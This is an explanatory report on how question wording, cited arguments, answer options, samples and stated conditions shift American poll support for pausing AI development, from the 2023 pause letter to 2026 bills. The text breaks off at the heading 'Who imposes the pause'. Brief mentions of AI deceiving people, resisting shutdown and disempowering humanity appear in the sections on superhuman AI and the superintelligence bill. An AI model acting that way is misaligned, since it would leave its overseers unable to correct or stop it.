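# How question wording and messages for and against change American support for pausing AI development

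## What do polls about pausing AI measure, and how can wording change the answer?

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether developers should halt or slow work on more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). A pause is a temporary halt to some or all AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed. A ban makes it illegal to develop some class of AI systems, although pollsters sometimes use the word for a temporary halt.

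The results lie very far apart. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a six-month pause, and 69% supported it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between safety rules for AI companies and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems. Only 21% chose the ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). (Toplines are the document in which a pollster publishes the exact questions and the overall percentages.)

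Much of the 48-point gap between the two figures probably comes from what the two pollsters asked, rather than from a drop in support over the three years between them. Americans' general opinion of AI has grown more negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in 2021 Pew Research Center found about two Americans more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned, and that by 2026 the ratio was above five to one. Worrying about AI is not the same as wanting a pause, but it would be surprising if support for a pause fell by 48 points while worry was growing.

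### The parts of a pause question

The proposal YouGov tested comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22 of that year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signers wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race toward ever larger models. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023.

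YouGov told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders", fearing "profound risks to society and humanity", had signed a letter asking researchers to pause work on "certain large-scale AI systems" worldwide for at least six months. It then asked whether respondents would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". This two-sentence question has seven parts that a pollster can change.

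| Part | YouGov's choice in April 2023 | Other choices open to a pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | One sentence about the letter | None, or a longer briefing |
| People cited | Supporters of a pause | Critics as well, or nobody |
| Thing paused | "Some kinds of AI development" | Systems above a stated level of power; all AI |
| Length | Six months | Several years; no fixed length |
| Condition for ending | None | Proof of safety; stronger regulation |
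| Actor | Researchers in the introduction, nobody in the question itself | AI companies; Congress; a group of governments |
| Answers offered | Support or oppose, strongly or somewhat | A neutral answer; a choice between two policies |

YouGov's question was less specific than the letter, whose signers set the limit at GPT-4. "Some kinds of AI development" could cover a chatbot, a weapons program or software for reading X-rays, and each respondent had to decide which kinds to think about. The question also didn't say who would carry out the pause. Someone might welcome a voluntary pause by companies but dislike a federal law, yet an answer of "support" could refer to either.

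The AI Policy Institute described a temporary ban that would keep more powerful systems illegal until research had proved them safe. This conditional pause could last much longer than six months, or forever if the systems are never proved safe. Neither YouGov nor the signers of the letter set such a condition for ending the halt.

The same wording can mean different things at different times. In spring 2023, "more powerful than existing systems" meant roughly "beyond GPT-4". By June 2026 it referred to far stronger systems, so a pollster who repeated the phrase would be asking about a different technology.

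### How respondents arrive at an answer

Few people already have a settled opinion on halting the training of AI models, so most respondents form one during the survey. Survey researchers commonly describe this process in four steps. Respondents interpret the question (comprehension), search their memory for anything relevant (retrieval), combine what comes to mind into a view (judgment), and pick the option that fits that view best (response). Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues use these names in *Background Papers*, written in the 1980s for a project on surveys and cognitive science. Question wording can affect each step.

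Respondents misinterpret questions more often than pollsters tend to assume. Tourangeau and colleagues describe research finding that the phrase "big government" called up four distinct images: welfare and overspending, a government serving the wealthy, federal power over the states, and bureaucracy. People with different images tended to hold different political attitudes, and there seemed to be no way to predict which image a respondent would have in mind. "AI development" is surely no more precise. A longer question can help by giving people more context. So YouGov's introduction may have both informed respondents about the proposal and tilted them toward it, and the two effects are hard to separate.

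At the retrieval step, a pollster can supply a consideration that the respondent would not otherwise have thought of. In polling on the Korean War, Gallup asked Americans whether the United States had "made a mistake in deciding to defend Korea", while the National Opinion Research Center asked whether it was right or wrong to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion". The second question consistently drew more support for the war. One explanation is that mentioning Communism reminded respondents of a goal that most Americans already approved of. Mentioning "profound risks" in a question about AI could have a similar effect.

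Wording should have more influence on an unfamiliar subject, because an argument in the question counts for more when respondents have few thoughts of their own. In the psychologist Norman Anderson's information integration theory, one account of judgment, people combine what they know by simple rules such as averaging. Suppose a respondent has one lukewarm thought about pausing AI, worth +1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the pollster adds a strong argument worth +5. A plain average moves this person to +3, but someone with nine such thoughts moves only to +1.4. Real people do not weigh everything equally, and there is evidence that they give more weight to what they hear first, which could matter when a pollster cites supporters before critics.

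Finally, respondents have to fit their views to the answers offered. Someone with no leaning either way has no accurate answer if the only choices are "support" and "oppose". A middle option such as "neither support nor oppose" is for people who are neutral, while "not sure" is for people who have not formed a view. Many respondents can choose these options when they are available. Roser notes that 37% chose the middle answer to Pew's 2026 question about excitement and concern. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of such answers by around 20 percent, whatever the subject.

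The four-step model assumes that respondents make an effort. According to *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009), some respondents instead go through all four steps carelessly and settle for the first acceptable answer. Others skip retrieval and judgment and look for a cue in the wording that points to an answer they could defend if asked. People are more likely to take these shortcuts when the question is difficult, when they are tired or uninterested, and when they have not already formed a judgment on the issue. At least the last of these conditions applies when people who have never considered pausing AI are asked about it. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) treats this account as a useful supplement to the four-step model because that model neglected motivation.

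### "Forbid" and "allow"

The best-known case of a single word changing a poll result is an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941. A random half of the sample answered the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half got the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them, according to *Forbid Or Allow?* by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News.

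Tourangeau and colleagues give lower figures for the same experiment, 62% and 46%, because they include people without an opinion in the total. On the "allow" version, 21% said yes and 62% said no, so 75% of those with an opinion said no (62 out of 83). On the "forbid" version, 46% said yes and 39% said no, so 54% of those with an opinion said yes (46 out of 85). The gap is 16 points if people without an opinion are included and 21 points if they are left out. This choice also affects comparisons between AI polls.

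Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and discussed it in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Researchers found similar gaps on other subjects. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of respondents agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In that year's US General Social Survey, 19% wanted the law to forbid marriages between Black and white people, but 32% said that the law should not allow them.

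Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) supported a different explanation, based on indifferent respondents, in four experiments with 1,008 German adults. These respondents don't want to forbid something or to endorse it by allowing it, so they add to the "no" answers on both versions of the question.

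If that is right, calling a proposal a "ban" or saying it would make AI development "illegal" should reduce support somewhat among Americans who are indifferent to AI, compared with the milder "pause". This prediction comes from experiments on other topics, and the size of the effect is unknown. The effect does not always appear. When the General Social Survey asked in 1989 about a speech by an admitted communist, nearly the same share would forbid it (34%) as would not allow it (35%). Frankovic regards double-digit gaps as the exception in wording experiments.

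### Separating wording from everything else

Rugg could attribute the gap to one word because chance alone decided which respondents heard it. In a split-sample experiment like this, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, politics, knowledge of AI and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The groups also answer during the same days and after the same earlier questions. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, uses the term confound for any other difference between groups that could have produced the result. Random assignment removes confounds that come from respondents' own traits.

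A comparison of two separate polls has no such protection. The polls behind the 69% and 21% figures differ in nearly every row of the table above. They were also taken three years apart, one among adults and the other among likely voters. Even the same question can get different results. YouGov asked a second sample its original question in April 2023, as one arm of a wording experiment, and support was 61% instead of 69%. The eight-point difference might be because the second sample consisted of adult citizens, because the publicity around the letter was a little older, or because respondents had just answered questions about human extinction.

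Earlier questions in a survey can change answers to later ones a good deal. In a German survey that Tourangeau and colleagues describe, 30% of respondents called potatoes a particularly German food when asked about potatoes first, compared with 48% when asked about rice first.

Asking several versions of a question in one survey is also not enough if too much changes between them. In 1945 Gallup found 63% in favor of government money for unemployed workers for a limited time. A version that specified $25 a week for up to 26 weeks, for workers with dependents, got 46%, and when Gallup asked whether people would pay higher taxes for such payments, 34% said yes. The amount, the duration, the recipients and the source of the money all varied, so nobody can tell which of them lowered support. To learn whether a condition for ending a pause matters, a pollster has to change only that condition.

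Split samples also can't show which people would have answered differently with the other wording, because each person answers only one version. The pollster sees only the net difference between groups. If a mention of technology leaders wins over some people and puts off an equal number, the totals match and the wording appears to have no effect. Asking everyone both versions would avoid this, but Krosnick advises against it in most cases. People remember their earlier answer and want to stay consistent with it, or they assume that a repeated question must mean something new.

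### Margins, net support and samples

A poll's margin of error is the most its figure would usually differ from the true one if chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of n people and the usual 95% level of confidence, it is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3 points for 1,000 people. Weighting the sample to match the population on traits such as age and education normally widens the margin, which probably explains why the AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for 1,007 people. The difference between two groups has a larger margin than either group's figure, about 6 points when 1,000 people are split in half, so a split-sample experiment of ordinary size can miss a wording effect of 3 or 4 points. A bigger sample shrinks the margin but doesn't make the question more neutral. The simple formula gives a margin below 1 point for YouGov's 20,810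 respondents, but that precision applies only to the question they answered.

Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. YouGov's result of 69% for and 13% against gives net support of +56. This figure is useful for comparing polls with different shares of undecided people, but it doesn't show how large those shares are. For example, 40% for and 30% against gives +10, and so does 55% for and 45% against.

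Pollsters recruit a probability sample by random selection from the population, for example by dialing random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, from which the pollster picks respondents and weights them to resemble the public. Roser leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison of AI surveys because he considers them open to serious bias. YouGov uses its own opt-in panel, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) lists opt-in web panels as the source of its respondents. Both the 69% and the 21% therefore come from opt-in panels, so the difference between opt-in and probability samples cannot explain the gap between them.

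## Did citing supporters and critics of the 2023 pause letter change support?

YouGov asked 20,810 adults about the pause letter on April 3, 2023, five days after Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed it. YouGov (2023) found that 69% supported a six-month pause, 41% strongly and 28% somewhat. Another 9% somewhat opposed a pause, 4% strongly opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

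By then the letter already had prominent critics, but YouGov's question didn't mention their objections. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and argued that it could not work unless governments enforced it. He said that governments would harm competition and set a terrible precedent if they paused technologies they did not understand. Fortune also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who thought the letter fed the hype about AI while claiming to point out its dangers.

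Commentators soon objected that the wording was one-sided because it cited only the proposal's supporters. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until 2024, notes that the respondents behind the 69% figure had just read "a pro-pause message". On April 10, *The Politics Of AI* (Druke, 2023), an episode of the FiveThirtyEight politics podcast, also raised doubts about the same poll's question on human extinction, asking whether it was a good or bad use of polling. YouGov was already running a second poll that addressed some of the complaints.

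### Three versions of the question

For the second poll, which ran from April 7 to 11, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. The shortest version contained only the question, without the introduction. The original version included the sentence about the letter. The two-sided version followed that sentence with one about critics, who said that the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

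| Who the question cited | Poll | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters only | April 3 | 69% | 13% | +56 |
| Nobody | April 7–11 | 57% | 22% | +35 |
| Supporters only | April 7–11 | 61% | 19% | +42 |
| Supporters and critics | April 7–11 | 60% | 20% | +40 |

Support was 4 points higher when the question cited the letter than when it cited nobody, and 3 points higher when it also cited the critics. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have "little effect here, at least for the wording tested". On all three versions of the question, frequent users of AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose it, because far fewer were unsure.

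Other accounts of this experiment differ by a point. AI Impacts reports 58% support and 23% opposition without mentioning the three wordings. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) cites YouGov's toplines for a range of 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition, with 60% support and 21% opposition on the two-sided version. Rounding probably explains the difference. For example, if 29.6% strongly support a pause and 27.8% somewhat support it, the total of 57.4% rounds to 57%, but the rounded parts, 30% and 28%, add up to 58%.

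### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

YouGov gave a margin of error of about 3 points for this poll. That margin is for all 1,000 respondents, and only about 333 of them answered each version. To judge a gap between two versions, the first step is its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance produces. With p for the share in favor and n for the size of each group, the formula is:

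√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the gap between the versions that got 57% and 61% is √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333), or 0.038. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. The observed gap was 4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 3.5-point fall in support to an 11.5-point rise when a pollster cites the letter. For the critics' sentence, the same calculation gives a range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The margin is larger for net support, at about 12 points for the difference between +35 and +42.

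These ranges are somewhat too narrow because they treat the sample as unweighted. If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, the margin grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + s²). In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 citizens that June, s was 0.627, which gives a factor of 1.18 and raises the margin from 2.2 points without weighting to the 2.6 points YouGov reported. In YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), a poll of 1,000 citizens later in April, the reported margin was 3.4 points, about a tenth more than the 3.1 points without weighting. Weights like these would raise the 7.5 points to between 8 and 9.

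The experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect. If citing the letter raised support by 5 points, a test with 333 people per version would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a difference larger than its margin of error. The true effect would have to be about 11 points for that chance to reach 80%. Having the same chance of detecting a 4-point effect would take around 2,400 people per version, before weighting. YouGov's first poll had 20,810 respondents, which was more than enough. If YouGov had split them among the three wordings, the margin of error on each difference would have been under 2 points.

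YouGov's "little effect" is fair if it means that the experiment found no very large effect. The results give no good reason to believe that the effect is zero, or even below 5 points.

### What the three versions had in common

A second reason for caution is the order of the questions, which more respondents would not have fixed. Before the pause question, everyone in the second poll had answered questions about how likely humanity was to end and about nine things that might end it, including AI. The first poll had asked about the pause before extinction, and YouGov chose the new order because it worried that the mention of "profound risks" had skewed the answers about extinction. But the new order meant that even respondents whose version cited nobody had just thought about AI ending humanity. The phrase "profound risks" would have added little for them, so the experiment may well understate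 its effect on people who have not just been asked about extinction.

News coverage could have had a similar effect. Some respondents had presumably already heard about the letter, and some had heard the objections to it. For these people, the version without arguments only left out points they already knew. The experiment measured the effect of repeating the arguments in the question, not the effect of hearing them for the first time. A pollster choosing a wording needs to know the effect of repeating them.

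The two-sided wording was also not very balanced. It described the supporters as "more than 1,000 technology leaders" who had signed a letter, but gave no number, profession or names for the critics. The only arguments it gave against a pause were that the risks were overstated and that benefits would be lost. It left out Ng's point about enforcement and how a pause might hurt the United States if other countries carried on. But the critics' view came last before the question, which could have helped their side. A stronger case against a pause might have lowered support by more than a point, and YouGov's qualification about "the wording tested" allows for that possibility.

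The sentence about the letter added an endorsement from people who know the technology and a reason for the pause, and it made the proposal less vague by mentioning "large-scale AI systems" and a worldwide halt. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* suggest that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power, which is much narrower than what a respondent might imagine from the short version. Some of the 4-point difference, if it is real, could come from people who liked the proposal more once they knew roughly what it was. Separating the effect of the endorsement from that of the explanation would require another version that described the proposal without saying who was behind it.

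### Why did the same words get 69% and then 61%?

The supporters-only question was identical in the two polls, yet support was 8 points lower in the second. That drop is twice the largest gap between any two wordings within the second poll. There are four obvious possible causes, and the evidence on some is better than on others.

Chance, the easiest explanation to check, probably doesn't account for the whole 8-point gap. The margin of error on the difference is a little over 5 points, or about 6 with typical weights, and nearly all of it comes from the small group in the second poll. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred tries. It could still explain a good part of the gap, because the real difference might be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

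The switch from adults to adult citizens can explain only a little. Noncitizens make up less than a tenth of American adults. Even if all of them favored a pause, adding them to citizens, 61% of whom support one, would bring overall support to less than 65%. A realistic difference of opinion between citizens and noncitizens would change overall support by about a point at most.

Timing is the explanation YouGov hinted at when it noted that the first poll came shortly after the release of the letter. But the second poll began only four days after the first, so the effect of the publicity would have had to fade very quickly. It also did not keep fading. When YouGov asked the version without arguments again on June 1–5, 56% supported a pause and 20% opposed one, almost the same as the 57% and 22% in April. A brief peak in the days after the letter came out, followed by a flat line, would fit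 these numbers. So would no effect of timing at all. (The June result is not free of context either. In the published list, the question comes right after one about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 55% had agreed that it should.)

The two polls also differed in their earlier questions. In the first poll, respondents had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than people. AI Impacts reports that 57% thought this likely and another 6% thought it had already happened. Someone who has just pictured machines smarter than humans may be more receptive to a pause. In the second poll, AI was one item on a list of threats, and it came fifth. About two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about world war, compared with 46% for AI. AI may have seemed less urgent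 next to nuclear war than it would have alone. But questions about the end of the human race could also have pushed people toward caution. Without an experiment that varies the question order, nobody can say whether the list raised or lowered support for a pause.

Concern about AI causing human extinction was 46% in both polls, even though YouGov had changed the order and lead-in for that question too. This suggests that the second sample was not simply less worried about AI. It is possible, but would be an odd coincidence, that the new question order raised a less worried sample's stated concern by exactly enough to hide the difference. Worry about extinction is also only one of the things that influence a person's view on a pause.

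Answers to an identically worded question differed by 8 points within a single month, so a gap of that size between two polls with different wording is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

### Rethink Priorities' version

Later in April, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its own poll, partly to test whether YouGov's result would hold with a more neutral question. Elsey and Moss date the poll to April 14 in their report, although the version Rethink Priorities posted on an online forum also gives April 21. They estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral, and 4% didn't know. Net support was +26, compared with +40 on YouGov's two-sided wording.

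Elsey and Moss were concerned about demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. So they wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, then added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders". This is better balanced than YouGov's version because it describes both sides as technology leaders and gives no number for either. Elsey and Moss thought the more neutral framing might explain the lower support.

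Citing supporters and critics may have changed support, but the two polls also differed in other ways. YouGov offered four degrees of support and opposition plus "not sure", while Rethink Priorities added a neutral answer. Rethink Priorities also drew its respondents from a different source, Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It recruited 2,523 people and kept the 2,444 who consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks. The invitation mentioned only a survey about "current attitudes", so that people with a special interest in AI would not be more likely to sign up.

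The two polls also calculated their percentages differently. Rethink Priorities used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method for estimating national opinion from a sample that does not resemble the nation. A statistical model first predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. The researchers then use the model to predict the answer for every combination of these traits, and average the predictions according to how common each combination is among American adults. That average is the 51%. YouGov instead picked panel members to match a random sample from a large Census Bureau survey and then weighted their answers. Both methods are respectable, but they can correct only for the traits they include.

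The neutral answer seems unlikely to be the main cause of the 9-point drop in support, from 60% to 51%. About 20% of respondents took no side on YouGov's two-sided version, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities poll, so most of the neutral group could be people who would have told YouGov they were not sure. Among respondents who took a side, support was 75% in YouGov's poll (60 out of 80) and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll (51 out of 76). That share would not have changed if the neutral answer had drawn supporters and opponents away in proportion to their numbers. To lower it, the neutral answer would have had to draw away a larger proportion of supporters than of opponents, and there is no obvious reason for that. In YouGov's June poll, lukewarm supporters outnumbered lukewarm opponents by two to one (26% to 13%), while supporters as a whole outnumbered opponents by almost three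 to one. If lukewarm people on both sides had moved to a neutral answer at the same rate, the share of support among the rest would have gone up.

The sample is a more serious alternative to the wording as an explanation. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. In a Monmouth University phone poll that January, 9% expected more good and 41% more harm. Elsey and Moss called this their largest departure from earlier polls and could not fully explain it. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may sound frightening, and had offered fewer answer options. But people who take online studies on Prolific may also like technology more than other Americans do. Elsey and Moss found that those who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so a sample too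 favorable toward AI would have lowered support for a pause under any wording. Adjusting for age or education would not necessarily remove this bias.

To test one version of this worry, Elsey and Moss reweighted the answers by how often respondents used the internet and got nearly the same results. This eases the concern about people who are rarely online, but it doesn't show whether Prolific users differ from other frequent internet users.

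The Rethink Priorities result is consistent with YouGov's experiment but does not confirm that two-sided wording lowers support. YouGov's margin of error was wide enough that such wording could have lowered support by about 8 points. A direct test would randomly assign people in a single sample to one of the two organizations' questions, with or without the neutral answer. With a few thousand people in each group, it could show how much of the drop was due to more balanced wording.

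These choices affected the level of support much more than whether supporters outnumbered opponents. Even in the Rethink Priorities poll, twice as many people supported a six-month pause as opposed it. Supporters were ahead in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined, including men, who were about one and a half times as likely as women to be opposed. Democrats and Republicans did not clearly differ.

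One-sided wording could plausibly explain only part of the gap between 69% and 21% support. Support was 18 points lower in the Rethink Priorities poll than in YouGov's first poll, but the Rethink Priorities poll had a neutral answer, a different sample, different preceding questions and a different estimation method as well as more balanced wording. The AI Policy Institute's 21% was another 30 points lower, but that poll tested a much stricter proposal.

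## Does support depend on what is paused, for how long and until when?

Polls don't consistently show more support for a six-month pause than for one that could last for decades, though the shorter pause would restrict AI developers less. In summer 2025, the polling company Verasight asked about a pause with no fixed length, and nearly as many people supported it as had supported a six-month pause in YouGov's first poll.

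Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4. They were told that "some experts" wanted a "temporary pause" on work toward AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 36.1% strongly favored the idea, 30.6% somewhat favored it, 11.3% somewhat opposed it, 5.0% strongly opposed it and 16.9% were not sure. In total, 67% were in favor and 16% against, compared with YouGov's 69% and 13%.

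The close match could be the result of large effects that cancel out. An open-ended pause is a bigger commitment than a six-month one, which may have reduced support for Verasight's proposal. But the proposal covered only systems that outperform people at most tasks. Nobody had such a system in 2025, so respondents could support the pause without expecting to lose any AI tool they used. Verasight also cited experts in favor and no critics, much as YouGov had cited technology leaders.

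A milder proposal can get less support than a pause. In January 2024, 47% wanted to slow AI development down rather than speed it up, according to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024). That is 20 points below support for the pause, although this earlier question gave an argument for each side and 29% of respondents chose neither.

### Which systems the pause covers

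The closest comparison of different AI systems comes from a survey of 2,000 adults, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey from September 29 to October 5, gives a fuller account in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI would pursue complex goals independently and "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". For each kind, respondents rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible risks as reasons not to. They also said whether and how its development should go ahead.

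| View on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Total for these two answers | 57% | 64% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Other answers and not sure | 26% | 20% |

The institute's headline figure is that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Nearly half of them rejected the technology permanently, and the rest would accept it once it was proven safe.

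Because the same people answered both questions in the same week, differences in sample or date can't explain why "never" rose by 13 points from expert-level to superhuman AI. The share that wanted development to go ahead normally or quickly hardly changed. On balance, the extra caution came from people with intermediate views and from people who had wanted proof of safety for expert-level AI. (Bryson Gillette's summary puts the share for normal or quick development of expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but the firm's detailed breakdowns give 17%.)

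Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Critics warned of "significant risks" in the description of expert-level AI and "extreme risks" in the description of superhuman AI. The second description also included the view of many researchers that moving from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. People asked about both technologies may also feel that the pollster expects different answers, because one is plainly more extreme. Krosnick's advice against asking everyone both versions of a question applies here.

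Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% gave one of the two cautious answers about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. The quiz questions partly explain this gap, because some were about whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. People who know about those abilities have heard some of the main reasons for worry. But people who described themselves as experts were more open than others to unrestricted development.

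Only 30% wanted to rule out superhuman AI forever, yet a year later 68% of likely voters supported a bill that included a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the ban and the pause as a single proposal. The news site Common Dreams reported that 25% were opposed.

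A single answer about two policies doesn't measure support for either one. At least 68% must favor each policy if people said yes only when they liked both, but support for each could be as low as 34% if they said yes when they liked either. The answer options probably matter too. The 2025 survey had a separate answer for people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety, but Data for Progress reported only support and opposition. If most of those people chose support, the result would be close to the 64% who gave one of the two cautious answers in 2025. Opinion may also have shifted during the year between the polls.

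The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches people is closer to the 2025 survey's expert-level AI, which only 17% wanted to prohibit forever. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Voters who picture such systems would be supporting a narrower ban than the bill's.

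### When the pause ends

The Future of Life Institute's survey produced a second figure of 64%, the share who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Respondents rated the pause on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle.

Respondents rated several other approaches on the same scale and could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% support and a halt got 64%, so at least 37% of respondents (73 + 64 − 100) supported both. Among those who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. Many respondents evidently supported ideas that sounded good to them without treating those ideas as rival policies.

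When respondents had to choose, far fewer wanted to stop. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, adults picked one of four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% said they should slow down. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published earlier that month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

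| Poll | What would stop | When it could resume | Answers offered | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, nobody cited | "Some kinds of AI development" | After six months | Support or oppose | 57% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Systems that "outperform humans at most tasks" | Once stronger regulations exist | Favor or oppose | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Advanced AI | Once it is proven safe | Support, oppose or neither | 64% |
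| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Advanced AI; superintelligence | Once a regulator sets rules; never | Support or oppose | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | "Powerful AI systems" | Once their safety can be evaluated | One of four options | 30% |

These two polls provide no good evidence that people care which of the two conditions ends a pause. Taken literally, the institute's pause is stricter, because an advanced AI system might never be proven safe, while Congress could meet Verasight's condition by passing a law. But support for the two pauses differed by 3 points, which is less than the difference's margin of error of about 4 points. The institute also offered a neutral answer, and some lukewarm supporters may have chosen it.

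Quinnipiac's condition sounds easier to meet than proof of safety, since an evaluation could take only weeks and could find the system unsafe. Yet its proposal got less than half as much support as the institute's. The option of choosing a slowdown explains this gap much better than the difference between "evaluated" and "proven" does. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for an identically worded temporary ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was safety standards.

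### Why "until proven safe" may raise support

Opposing a pause "until proven safe" is more awkward than opposing a six-month pause, because it sounds like accepting systems that nobody has proved safe. The condition links the policy to an aim that most people already share, as the mention of a Communist invasion did in the Korean War question. People can easily justify opposing a six-month pause on the grounds that it might be too short to achieve anything or might let a competitor catch up.

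That aim is very popular. According to *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, 79% of voters want AI companies to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Neither requirement is a pause. A company could keep training new models for years under a rule that applied only to their release. But someone who strongly supports safety testing may say yes to a conditional pause because of the condition, without thinking much about the halt.

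Asking about a pause that lasts until a condition is met also lets respondents imagine pauses of different lengths. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 want no pause, 40 would accept a pause of up to a year, and 30 would accept a pause of any length. A six-month pause would get 70 supporters and a five-year pause 30. If the pollster asks about a pause until AI is proven safe, the 30 who would accept any length say yes, and so do those of the 40 who expect the proof within a year. If half of the 40 expect it that soon, support is 50%, but 20 of those 50 supporters would turn against the pause if it lasted more than a year.

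In this example, vagueness about length makes the conditional pause more popular than a five-year pause but can't make it more popular than a six-month one. For that, some people who reject the six-month pause must support the conditional one. Some may think six months is too short to be useful, and others may respond to the word "safe". Uncertainty about length should therefore help a conditional pause most when it is compared with a long fixed pause, while the awkwardness of rejecting safety should also help it against a short one.

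A condition could also reduce support. Someone who would accept a six-month pause might see that nobody knows how to prove an advanced system safe, and conclude that the pause amounts to a permanent ban. People who trust AI companies may dislike having to presume that new systems are dangerous.

In the table, support-or-oppose questions with a condition got 64–68% support, compared with 57% for the six-month question that cited nobody. The condition doesn't necessarily explain the difference of 7 to 11 points, because the later polls covered more advanced systems, Americans had become more worried about AI in the meantime, and Verasight cited experts. YouGov's first poll also shows that an unconditional pause can get just as much support.

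### Who imposes the pause

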